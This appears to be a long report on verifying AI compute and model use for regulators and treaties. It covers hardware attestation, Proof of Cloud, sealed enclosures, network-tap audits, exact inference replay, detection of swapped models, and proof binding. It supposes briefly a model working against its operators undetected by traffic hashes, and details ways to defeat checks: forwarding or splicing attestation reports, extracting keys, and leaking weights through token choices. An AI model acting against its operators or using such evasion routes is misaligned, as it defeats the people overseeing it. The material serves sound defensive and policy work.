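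Speed may be the larger problem. Large training clusters usually let a network card read a GPU's memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia's confidential mode blocks this, so data has to go from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the second GPU. In their tests, the encrypted path between a CPU and a GPU carried about 10 gigabytes a second, about a fifth of the 50 gigabytes a second that a 400-gigabit network link can carry.

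Asad and Grunseid did not measure work across servers, where the effect would depend on how often the servers exchange data. A training method whose servers communicate rarely, such as DiLoCo, would lose much less than ordinary training. A newer standard, TDISP, should eventually let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly within the protected area, but the hardware and drivers in their tests did not yet support it. No one has yet measured a large run, so the 10–13% figure applies only to one server and is probably too low for 500 servers connected in the usual way.

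### Who has to be trusted

Even if every check passes, the licensor still relies on several parties.

- **The chip makers.** Intel and Nvidia certify the keys, and either could certify a false device or be forced to. For a state that rejects the maker's chips altogether, these signatures prove nothing.
- **The firmware.** Nvidia publishes some of its driver code, but most of the software behind the GPU's protections is closed. Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million locations through which the host can read GPU settings. With the protections on, 1,042 still returned values, and Nvidia does not publicly document what most of them do. The security firm CENSUS also found that customers can't independently verify the firmware on which the rest of the system depends.
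- **The verifier.** A dishonest or compromised verifier could approve a bad report. The licensor can run Nvidia's verification software locally, but it still needs Nvidia's reference values and revocation records.
- **Whoever has physical access.** Researchers have extracted attestation keys from machines they could physically access, as Rezabek and colleagues report, and chip makers place such attacks outside their threat model, a position that Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirms.

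Some descriptions leave out this last limit. The research organisation RAND, in its glossary entry *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, repeats a company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". Nvidia is more careful in its white paper, which says that confidential mode protects against basic physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between processor and GPU, but excludes "sophisticated" ones.

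The damage from an extracted key depends on what the attestation was protecting. A thief with the key from one server could impersonate that server, obtain the licensor's decryption key and copy the weights. A regulator counting operations is less exposed, because false reports made with that key would all carry the identity of one processor. If an operator tried to pass them off as reports from 500 servers, a verifier that accepts each identity only once would catch the fraud. To fake reports for the whole run, the operator would need keys from most of the servers.

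### Proof of Cloud

An ordinary TDX report shows what code is running on a genuine Intel processor, but not who has custody of the processor. The Singapore company could tell the licensor that its servers are in a reputable data centre when they are in its own warehouse, where it can work on them undisturbed. Signal timing might show that the servers are somewhere in Malaysia, but it couldn't distinguish the warehouse from the data centre.

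Rezabek and colleagues add evidence from the data centre's owner. Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records how the server started and signs the record. The owner issues a certificate for each TPM in its buildings, so the verifier has one signature traceable to Intel and another traceable to the data centre. Both must come from the same server, because otherwise the company could run the virtual machine in its warehouse and forward the TPM request to an honest server in the data centre.

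How the two signatures are tied together depends on who runs the hypervisor.

A virtual machine run by the data centre normally gets a virtual TPM, which is a software version of a TPM. The virtual TPM and the TDX registers both record how the virtual machine started, so the verifier can compare the records and reject a mismatch. The check relies on the data centre to operate the virtual TPM honestly.

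If the customer rents the whole server and installs its own hypervisor, the design relies on the physical TPM. Intel hardware measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM as the server starts. The physical TPM unlocks the virtual TPM's signing key only if those measurements are correct. The virtual machine includes a hash of the matching public key in its TDX report. A customer who changes the hypervisor can't use the signing key, and a TPM in another building has a different key.

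Rezabek and colleagues built this on Google's servers and formally proved that it prevents forwarding if the hardware is sound and nobody tampers with it inside the data centre. If the TPM evidence fails, the licensor still has the protection of ordinary TDX. The design does not yet work with AMD's processors, which lack registers for software measured after launch.

Google offers a simpler check. Each TDX report comes with a certificate that contains an identifier for the server's processor platform. According to Flashbots, a blockchain company that employs several of the Proof of Cloud researchers, anyone can look up the identifier in a public Google registry to see whether the machine belongs to Google. Intel has announced a similar system, Platform Ownership Endorsement. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes it as aimed specifically at physical attacks.

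The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies, is building a shared registry for smaller data centres. According to iExec's *Proof of Cloud*, several members must approve each machine before the registry links its hardware identifier to a physical location. The registry was still tiny in December 2025, when zkVerify (2025) announced that a sixth machine would follow within weeks. Members promote the scheme commercially, so a regulator would want to know how carefully they inspect each site.

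All these methods move trust to the data centre's owner. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a large cloud company would lose far more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers. As with attested training, this argument is convincing when the suspected cheat is a customer but much weaker when it is the owner. It is also weaker if a government can order the owner to cooperate and keep quiet.

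### Tamper-evident enclosures

A regulator who doesn't trust the owner could have inspectors seal the servers. A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows whether someone has opened it. For example, inspectors could cover the joints with a seal that has a random pattern, photograph the pattern and compare it with the photograph at the next visit. A *tamper-responding* enclosure also erases the keys inside when its sensors detect a break-in. Banks use small devices of this kind to protect payment keys.

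Neither kind of enclosure has to keep the owner out. If the regulator finds a broken seal, it stops accepting reports from that server, and if the enclosure erases its keys, the intruder has nothing to extract. But the regulator won't find a broken seal until the next inspection, which could be too late for the licensor if a thief has already copied the weights. An enclosure that erases its keys therefore protects confidentiality much better.

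AI servers are harder to enclose than a bank's key store. In Asad and Grunseid's training tests, a GPU drew about 960 watts, so eight would give off nearly 8 kilowatts of heat. The enclosure needs openings for cooling, power and network cables, but nobody must be able to reach the electronics through them. Staff also have to open servers to repair them. If 2% of the company's 500 servers needed repair each month, inspectors would have to attend ten repairs a month and reseal the servers afterward.

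Inspectors could check a random sample of the seals, but this has the same limits as replaying random segments of a training run. Checking 45 of the 500 servers would catch an owner who had opened 25 of the 500 about 91% of the time, but would catch one who had opened a single server only 9% of the time, and one server is enough to steal the weights. Inspectors would also have to examine each server before sealing it, because a seal can't reveal earlier tampering.

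Seals could make Proof of Cloud useful even when the data centre's owner is under suspicion. The design needs someone to certify that each TPM is in a physically secure machine, but that does not have to be the owner. An inspectorate could issue the certificate after sealing a server and revoke it if a seal was broken or the owner refused a visit. The verifier would then automatically reject the server's next report, and the licensor would not release the key to that server again.

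## Checking computation without shared trusted hardware

Hardware attestation cannot settle a dispute between parties that have no chip maker they both trust. Suppose the United States and China agree that large data centres may run only models on a shared list, and that each may check the other's sites. Neither would have much reason to believe a report signed by the other's chips. A firm has the same problem if it buys a model's answers from a provider whose chip maker it doesn't trust. The party doing the checking needs evidence it can verify with its own equipment.

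### Correctness and completeness

Suppose one declared site has 4,000 chips and runs the customer-service assistant. The state that owns it (the prover) lists everything the chips did, and the other state (the verifier) checks the list. The list is *correct* if the chips did each piece of work as stated, and *complete* if they did nothing else. A list of ten million genuine answers from the approved assistant would be correct but incomplete if 1,000 of the chips also trained a secret model at night. If the site listed every job but attributed a banned model's answers to the approved one, the list would be complete but incorrect.

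*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that the declared work happened as declared, that it obeyed the rules, that known sites did no undeclared work, and that there are no unknown sites. A sensible cheat will exploit the task the verifier does worst. For example, if the verifier has a 95% chance of spotting false records but only a 20% chance of noticing a hidden data centre, the cheat will build one.

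### Taps, commitments and challenges

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya, proposes recording what enters and leaves the servers instead of trusting the servers. The recording device is a *network tap*, which copies the traffic on a cable.

1. The two states divide the AI servers into isolated units of perhaps a few hundred chips. Every cable leading out of a unit passes through one of the verifier's taps.
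2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, without interpreting the contents, and sends out only the hashes. These commit the prover to what its servers sent and received.
3. An optical splitter gives both states the same stream of hashes. The prover recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap isn't leaking anything else.
4. The prover keeps the original traffic and a manifest, which matches the hashes to the work it claims to have done.
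5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to a secure facility inside the prover's data centre.
6. The prover loads the matching traffic into the facility, along with the details needed to repeat the work.
7. At least three small clusters check the traffic against the hashes, rerun the computation and look for rule violations. Each state trusts one cluster, and a third party trusts another.
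8. If the clusters agree, the facility releases their verdict and as little else as possible.

The two states only have to trust simple physical parts rather than a shared chip. One such part is the splitter, which is two glass fibres fused together and can be inspected under a microscope. Cankaya is pessimistic about shared trusted electronics because arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build them for nuclear inspections and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

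The verifier can rerun the work even on GPUs it doesn't trust. It uses a small device of its own to send the GPUs the inputs but not the output the prover claimed, so a compromised GPU can't simply repeat that output.

If the prover can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the audit. A rerun that produces a different output is harder to interpret, because the prover may have lied or a hardware fault may have changed a number. If the clusters disagree, the facility releases nothing and people investigate.

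The design assumes a *covert adversary*, a state that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. An audit deters such a state when the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for being caught, exceeds the gain from cheating. Cankaya presents the paper as a draft for others to criticise, and nobody has built the whole system. The system also needs guards, cameras and radio sensors, because a single untapped cable would defeat it.

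### A gateway for all traffic

Even if the contents of the traffic are hashed, the prover could hide messages in the timing of packets or in spare header fields. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that also overwrites the spare fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Whoever chose the random numbers could hide a message in them, so each state commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two.

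The hashes could also leak the prover's secrets to the verifier. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the one that matches. Putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together, would prevent this.

The only prototype is a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,600 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues note that stock exchanges already use taps at such speeds and that other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits a second. Engineers can therefore probably solve the speed problem, but no one has yet built the combined device in hardware or let hostile experts attack it. Storage looks affordable. Hard drives to hold a year of outgoing traffic would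 cost about €22.5 million for 100,000 chips, or €900,000 for 4,000.

The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. If the verifier tolerates small rounding differences, the prover can sometimes choose between two almost equally likely tokens to hide data, at a rate of about 0.1 bits per token. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, the 4,000 chips could leak 100 kilobytes a second, enough to smuggle out a 200-gigabyte model in 23 days.

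The gateway makes it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, but it doesn't stop the work itself, and very short results might still get out. The verifier therefore also has to check that the declared work would have kept the chips busy. Even a small gap matters at a large site. If the records accounted for 95% of the capacity of 100,000 chips, the other 5% could perform more than 10^25 operations in sixty days, at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier. Cankaya suggests leaving no room for a second model by filling spare memory with random data and demanding random pieces of it back at short notice.

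### Checking a random sample

The formula for spot-checking training segments also works for these records. If a share p of them is false and the verifier checks n at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 1% are false and the verifier checks 300, that chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
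|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

If a fraction p of the records is false, the verifier needs roughly 3/p random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. When one record in a thousand is false, that is a feasible 3,000 checks, but when one in a million is false, it is three million. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for ten billion records as for a million.

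The 95% figure also depends on several assumptions:

- Every piece of work left a record. The verifier can't draw a record that doesn't exist, so sampling tests correctness and not completeness.
- The prover committed to the records before it could know which ones the verifier would pick.
- The verifier's choice was random, and the prover couldn't influence it.
- A check always exposes a false record. If it exposes only half of them, the chance of detection falls to 78%.
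- The false records contain their fair share of the work. A prover could pack a lot of computing into a few huge records, unless the verifier picks records in proportion to their compute.

A high chance of detection is also useless if honest records often fail. If hardware faults cause one in 1,000 honest records to fail, an honest prover has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 checks.

### Recomputing an answer exactly

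An audit can give a clear result only if an honest rerun matches the original, and rounding seems to prevent this. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model was given the same prompt 1,000 times with random word choice switched off and produced 80 different answers.

Much of this variation comes from the *batch size*, the number of requests a GPU processes together, which changes with demand. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, fixed the batch size, the GPU model, the software versions, the weights and the way the model was split between GPUs. Repeated runs of unmodified software then gave results identical to the last bit, except in a few routines for compressed weights, where parts of the GPU add to the same number in an order that can vary. A prover that avoids those routines would therefore only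 have to record its setup and the batch size at each step.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. In a test on one block of a 4-billion-parameter model, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched the GPU's. A verifier could therefore check a GPU's computation without owning a GPU. The rounding can also reveal an unreported request in a batch, although with long prompts the batch size often didn't affect the rounding.

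The amount of computation needed for imitation is uncertain. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that the arithmetic alone for 3,200 checks a day would occupy about three server processors, and that imitating the rounding would take at least ten times as many. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues put the overhead of emulating an AI chip at around 10,000 times, which would make it practical only at very small scales. Cankaya's program is an unoptimised proof of concept, so it doesn't settle the question. If the expert is right, the verifier could still rerun the work on GPUs of the same type and withhold the expected output from them.

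One reader objected to the whole approach in the comments on the paper's forum version, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. The reader argued that exact replay needs all the software to be deterministic at once, including maths libraries, compilers and custom code, that some of this code belongs to vendors who won't open it, and that any update could break determinism. The reader also argued that the burden would fall on honest users too, who would move their work to unmonitored machines.

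Cankaya replied that the common programs for running models are already deterministic under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made its V4 model's software deterministic for its own reasons, such as stable training. The prover also doesn't have to freeze its software, since a rerun only needs the version used at the time. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training. That seems right, because the experiments covered only inference, and some widely used training code still contains the racing additions. Deterministic replacements exist, but a treaty would have to require them.

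### Detecting a swapped model

Someone who pays for a model's answers may want to know whether that model produced them. A provider can save money by running a compressed copy of the model, or by sending some requests to a cheaper one.

Karvonen and colleagues check this by recomputing the choice of each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider shares the random seed that generated the noise, the verifier can run the finished answer through its own copy of the model, add the same noise and see whether each token in the answer has the highest total.

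With an honest provider, more than 98% of tokens match. The test detects a copy compressed to 4 bits within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. (AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.) Smaller changes can be harder to detect. For one of the models, a slight change in *temperature*, the setting for how random the choice of tokens is, was hard to tell from honest variation when the provider and verifier used different GPUs.

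A customer can run this test on an open model today by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the noise. Closed models are harder to test because the verifier needs the weights.

Other tests need only the text of the answers and a copy of the claimed model. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how unlikely the claimed model would be to produce each answer, adjusts for the provider's overall settings, and counts the answers that still look odd. One audit uses 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in fees. Across 26 services believed to be honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When a provider replaced 10% of answers with another model's, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and settings. But the test can miss a substitute closely related to the claimed model. In one combination, where the substitute was the previous version of the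 same model, it never caught 10% substitution and caught 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

Innocent changes can also look like substitution. *AgentProv* (2026) found that instructions added by a provider can cause text-based tests to report a substitution wrongly. Its own test is based on which tools a model chooses in set situations, and it told the two models apart in all 630 pairs tried. *API-TAIL* allows for some added instructions, but its 6.9% figure excludes services that openly add their own. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that flagged 78% of complete substitutions and 8% of small temperature changes. It also found that two providers' versions of the same model can sometimes be told apart, so a difference between services doesn't prove that either has swapped the model.

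These error rates are acceptable for a customer, who can respond to a suspicious result by changing provider, but they are too high for a treaty inspector. At a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, testing 1,000 honest services would produce about 69 false accusations. Repeating the test might not clear those services, because the setting that caused the first alarm would still be in place.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

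A zero-knowledge proof could show that committed weights produced an answer, without revealing the weights or needing a secure facility. The main obstacle is computing time. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. A later, general-purpose system needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model about half that size. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take zkLLM about 18 days to prove, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments, and call this impractical.

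Cankaya's estimate from the same measurement is much more hopeful. The 18-day figure assumes a separate proof for each token, but the prover can run the finished answer through the model in one pass, and zkLLM's pass covered 2,048 tokens. The prover also has to prove only the answers the verifier picks. One GPU could then produce about 108 proofs a day.

zkLLM's proving time grew roughly with the square root of the model's size. If that continued up to the company's 100-billion-parameter model, 300 proofs would occupy about eight GPUs for a day, out of 4,000. This extrapolates well beyond the models tested, and longer answers would cost more, but it suggests that occasional audits may be affordable long before anyone can prove every answer.

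There are still two gaps. First, like other early zero-knowledge systems, zkLLM doesn't reproduce the GPU's exact rounding, and doing so for a full language model is an open problem. Second, a provider could generate an answer with a different model, then run it through the approved one. To rule this out, the proof would also have to cover how each token was chosen, using a random seed fixed in advance.

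### False alarms and unmonitored links

Checking whether a model is on a list gives a yes-or-no answer. Some rules would instead ban uses, such as help with a biological weapon, and someone has to judge whether a model's answer breaks them. Cankaya proposes AI "inspector agents" that read the sampled records inside the secure facility. Readers of the forum version objected that these agents would raise many false alarms and that a cheat could hide among them. If the agents wrongly flagged 1% of records, 3,000 checks a day would produce about 30 false alarms. The working paper says the two states must agree in advance how to investigate alarms, but doesn't supply a procedure. The objection is much stronger against bans on uses than against a list of approved models.

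Another reader asked about training spread over several data centres, where the links between sites carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to guard. Cankaya would have inspectors tap randomly chosen links at unpredictable times, but expects that very large clusters will make such training mostly unnecessary. That expectation may be wrong, since methods like DiLoCo make it easier to train across sites.

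Readers also raised the case of a model that works against its own operators. Its traffic would match the hashes, because the hashes record whatever it did. The threat of sanctions against a state may not deter the model.

The audit also covers only data centres that the verifier knows about. Cankaya accepts that finding data centres requires tracking chips, but leaves chip tracking out of the design.

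### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be used to check declared work, search known sites for undeclared work and search for undeclared sites. To check declared work, the three technical layers use signed records, recorded traffic or partial reruns, and the other three rely on people. The table shows how each layer could be used to search for undeclared compute.

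| Layer | Undeclared work at a known site | A hidden site | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | Chips sign a record of all their work | Chips refuse to run without approval | Existing chips can probably be hacked |
| Network taps | Traffic doesn't fit the declared work | Inspectors follow chips from factory to destruction | The best taps need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Chips use too much power for the declared work | Tamper-proof servers refuse to run without approval | Imprecise readings |
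| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report it | Staff report it | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews with staff | Answers don't agree | Answers don't agree | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, hacking or intercepted messages | The same | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The methods for finding hidden sites in the tap and sensor rows could be swapped, since neither depends on taps or meters. Tracking chips from the factory works best for chips that haven't been made yet. Inspectors would have to reconstruct where existing chips went, and smugglers may have taken 450,000 to China, enough for over 100 sites of 4,000 chips each.

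Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but this seems overstated for two rival states, which would get little from features in chips they don't trust. The three layers that rely on people can also fail together, because a small team of loyal, closely watched staff could defeat whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work. Such secrecy has been difficult because AI development needs so many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will be able to report a violation, although some will still be needed to build and repair the data centre.

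The three layers based on people are the closest to ready because governments already use them. The technical layers need years of development, and giving every chip its own sensor could take millions of devices. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

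## Joining the proofs into rules for AI compute

Suppose the data centre in Kuala Lumpur receives three proofs with the Singapore company's order. A registry's credential shows that the customer has no parent company in an embargoed country. A hardware report shows that a server is running the agreed training program. The licensor's signature shows that the weights are the ones it released. All three proofs are genuine, but none concerns the job about to start. The credential belongs to a respectable firm that rents it out, the report came from a server in another building, and nobody will load the signed weights from their disk.

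*Binding* means tying several proofs to the same transaction so that nobody can mix proofs from different sources. Engineers developed the checks on customers, chips and models separately, so a rule that combines them has to add binding.

### How valid proofs come apart

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes an attack that combines proofs from two different machines. The attacker gets a genuine report from a server they are free to open up, downloads the certificate that a reputable data centre publishes for one of its own machines, and presents both. A verifier that checks the two separately will accept them.

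Sakurai's remedy is to put the processor's unique identifier in both proofs. Current Intel, AMD and Arm designs give each processor such an identifier, which appears in evidence that the maker has signed. The data centre signs a certificate for the same identifier, and the verifier accepts the pair only if the identifiers match. In tests on Intel processors, this added about 5 milliseconds. The check also works against an attacker who has extracted the signing key from their own server, because the maker's certificate links that key to the processor it came from.

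AMD and Intel have similar schemes, but AMD's is for cloud companies and Intel's covers only Intel processors. An organisation that uses Sakurai's version can vouch for its own machines without asking anyone, which members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance cannot do. That makes it cheap, but the verifier has to trust the organisation's claim that it guards the building.

A proof can also fall short inside a single server if it covers one program but not another that supplies its data. Suppose a protected program adds up the operations in the training run, and an ordinary program outside the protected area tells it when each step finishes. If the company alters the ordinary program to report only every second step, the protected program will sign half the true total, and its measurement will still be correct. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attesting the ordinary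 program as well. Whenever the ordinary program calls the protected one, a trusted background program hashes the caller. The two protected sides of the exchange share a key that they can derive only on the same machine, so the company can't forward a good measurement from a clean server. The design assumes that nobody can tamper with the core of the operating system while it is running.

The report must also be bound to the network connection, or an attacker could answer the licensor's challenge with someone else's genuine report and then receive the weights. *SEAT Architecture* (Ritz and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, sets three conditions. Both ends must share a value unique to the connection. They must derive a different code from it for each end, so that neither can pass off the other's report as its own. The protected hardware must then include its own end's code in the report it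 signs. The key that authenticates the connection must also come from inside the protected environment.

Released products have failed at this. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) found in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that when the two ends exchange evidence while still setting up the connection, an attacker can make a client accept evidence from a different machine. Several vendors confirmed vulnerabilities, and at least one now sends the evidence after the connection is complete. Ritz and colleagues' draft allows the exchange either during or after setup, and no finished standard settles which to use. In September 2026, the IETF working group's page, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, listed only one adopted document, on use cases.

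### The order from start to finish

No existing system joins all of these proofs. The procedure below illustrates how existing parts, some of them only prototypes, could be combined. It follows Salfeld-Nebgen's scheme, in which all statements about an action contain the same random identifier.

The *job number* is a nonce that the verifier, here an independent laboratory, generates for this order alone. The *job key* is a key pair that the coordinator, one of the 500 servers, creates inside its protected environment. The coordinator's hardware report contains the job number and a hash of the public key. The *job record* lists the hashes of all the statements about the order. The verifier signs the record and adds it to an append-only log like Sigstore's.

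| Who presents it | Statement, signed together with the job number | Who checks it | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Credential about its owners and parent | Data centre | The parent is in a listed country, or the company can't sign with the credential's key |
| The company's booking agent | Grant of 5.76 million chip-hours | Data centre | The grant is too small or has expired |
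| The data centre | Identifiers of 500 processors and 4,000 GPUs, with timed replies | Keeper of the chip registry | A chip is unlisted, belongs in another country or replies too slowly |
| The licensor | Hash of the weights, and the compute already used to train them | Verifier | The hash differs from the one in the order |
| The servers | Hardware reports | Verifier | A measurement or processor identifier doesn't match |
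| The verifier | Signed result and job record | Licensor | The result has expired or concerns another job |

Salfeld-Nebgen has the checker go through the statements in a fixed order. It checks each signature, then the identifier, then the expiry date, then whether anything is missing, and only then applies the rule. If any check fails, the answer is no.

The respectable firm can no longer rent out its credential quietly, because it would have to sign this job number with its own key and the record would name it as the customer. The booking agent's existing grant covers only 100,000 chip-hours, which 4,000 chips would use up in 25 hours, so an officer of the company has to sign a larger grant before the agent can place the order. If 40 of the chips are missing from the registry, the data centre has to replace them. If one server has an altered program, the coordinator leaves it out and the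 other 499 can start.

Binding also reveals the omission that would have kept the company's model under the EU threshold. The licensor's statement puts the operations already used for the weights in the same record as those planned for this run, for a total of 1.13 × 10^25. The job can go ahead, but the verifier's result shows that the company will have to notify the Commission if it offers the model in Europe.

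The licensor then encrypts the key to the weights with the job key. The coordinator passes it on only to servers whose reports contain the job number and a processor identifier on the data centre's list. When the run ends, a final report links the hash of the finished model to the starting weights, the data and the job number. Salfeld-Nebgen calls such a statement a receipt. Later actions can depend on it. For example, a data centre that will host the assistant could require the receipt before loading the model.

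Sixty days is long enough for the facts to change. If a restricted firm buys the company on day 20 and the registry renews its credentials monthly, the new owner can use the chips for ten days before the data centre stops the job. Ritz and colleagues make the same point about connections, where a fresh check limits further exposure but can't protect data already sent.

### What a credentialed customer could still do

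The company could pass every check and still cheat, for example by adding newly written malware to the training data. An attested search for known malware might miss it.

A firm in Shenzhen that owns no shares in the company could also pay it to train the model and then collect the weights. The ownership credential would still be accurate and the chips would still be in Kuala Lumpur. Or the company could move the finished model to a few rented chips and remove its safeguards there, in a job too small for anyone to check. It could also run a second job elsewhere through another company, under a different job number.

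Salfeld-Nebgen compares this problem to a doctor who follows every procedure while writing a prescription for an illegitimate purpose. Sardar and colleagues conclude more generally that successful attestation is "one input into governance" and doesn't prove that anyone has an AI agent under effective control.

The record is still useful against such a customer. To get the chips, the company had to state a false purpose under its own name, in a log it can't edit. If an employee later reports the arrangement with Shenzhen, investigators will know which chips, weights and data to ask about, and the company can't claim the job was someone else's.

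### Four premises

The argument for attestation-based rules has four premises: the rule concerns something measurable, the measurement reaches the verifier intact, the verifier is independent, and a failed check has a consequence. If any of these is false, the rule can fail even when every proof is valid.

Some rules depend on facts that a verifier can check directly, such as where a chip is, who owns a company or whether a model's hash is on a list. The EU's threshold is harder to defend because it uses a count of operations as a proxy for what the model can do. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari notes that the compute thresholds in the EU, the US and the UK do not cover computation after training. Ansari estimates that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. Perfect attestation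 of the second model's training would correctly show that it was far below the threshold. A rule could use test scores instead, but a developer could train a model to do badly on the test.

Whether the measurement arrives intact depends on the attacker. In the hardware study, Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial firms that want to avoid costs will mostly attack software, and signed firmware can largely stop them. Well-funded groups outside government can extract keys by measuring a chip's power draw, or disturb its voltage as it checks a licence. States can edit a chip's circuits directly, but only one chip at a time. A backdoor that a state inserted during design or manufacture would be in every chip, so it is the greater danger.

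Ansari concludes that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as an attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find. This standard is sensible for a compute limit but too low for protecting weights, because a thief can steal them from a single server.

The verifier has to be independent of the customer and the data centre, and ideally of the chip maker. It can't currently be fully independent of the chip maker, because the laboratory needs Nvidia's reference values and revocation records. Ritz and colleagues add that the relying party must confirm that the verifier applies the standards the relying party cares about. For example, an honest laboratory that accepts old firmware could approve a server that the licensor would have refused.

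The consequence is strongest when it is automatic. The licensor can withhold a key without a court order, whereas the Commission must investigate before it can impose a fine. Someone also has to learn of the failure, so it matters whether the Chip Security Act makes companies report missing chips. A consequence can also be too severe. If one faulty server shut down all 4,000 chips, operators would soon press for looser checks. Ritz and colleagues allow for restricting a connection after a failed check instead of ending it.

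All four premises are reasonably secure for a customer who rents chips in a country with working courts. They are much weaker for a state that owns its data centres, because the state has unlimited physical access, it may trust no verifier, and nobody can fine it.

### Twenty mechanisms in four settings

Ansari's hardware study supports this contrast. It covers seven mechanisms for monitoring compute, six for verifying claims and seven for enforcing rules. Ansari rates the readiness of each as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Some get two ratings because a simple version is closer to deployment than a secure one. Ansari then judges how well each mechanism fits four settings.

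| Setting | Mechanisms that fit best | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Billing records, workload classification, customer checks, TEE attestation, licensing of large training runs | Mostly deployable or near-term |
| Agreement between two states | Location checks, remote attestation, export controls, controls on chipmaking equipment | Partly in operation |
| Treaty with a verification body | Compute meters on chips, proof of training, guarantee processors, off-switches, inspections, controls on chipmaking equipment | The first four need research and development |
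| Industry self-regulation | Billing records, TEE attestation, internal licensing, cutting off customers | Mostly available, but voluntary |

Treaties therefore depend most on the mechanisms that are furthest from ready. Ansari cites an estimate that features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work started now, they would be in general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari also estimates that by some point between about 2032 and 2036, chipmaking will have spread to so many countries that no small group can insist on new features. In the worst case, the features would come into general use only around the time that such a group could no longer require them.

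Ansari advises governments to fund the research but not to pass laws that assume it has succeeded, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility. Domestic rules can start with the tools that work, while states agree on standards for chip registries and customer checks.

One person, rather than a panel of experts, assigned the ratings from published work, so they are a rough guide. At least one rating looks out of date. Ansari puts TEE attestation for AI chips under research and development, largely because the sources say it can't cover several GPUs at once. Systems that cover eight GPUs now exist, though nobody has shown one working across a large cluster. The main finding doesn't depend on this rating, because no treaty-grade compute meter or off-switch exists in any form.

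### A guarantee processor beside each chip

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, are the most complete proposal for filling the gap. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) note that rival states have no third party they would trust to inspect their AI work, and propose building a substitute into the hardware.

Each AI chip would share a tamper-responding enclosure with its memory and a second chip, the *guarantee processor*. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could count operations, hash data and sign the results. The company's 4,000 guarantee processors could also combine their records to certify that its run stayed under 10^25 operations, without revealing the exact number.

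After a break-in, the enclosure would erase its keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. The sensors would be separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could trigger them remotely.

The guarantees are flexible because authorised parties can update the rules. Depending on the configuration, those parties could be the chip's owner alone or a quorum of states. For example, the guarantee processor could require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if none arrived.

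Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* why the enclosure has to respond to tampering. Evidence of tampering is enough to verify claims about the past, because inspectors will find the broken seals. But a state that had promised not to train a larger model could openly break every seal and start training. Its promise is credible only if breaking the enclosure also ruins the chip.

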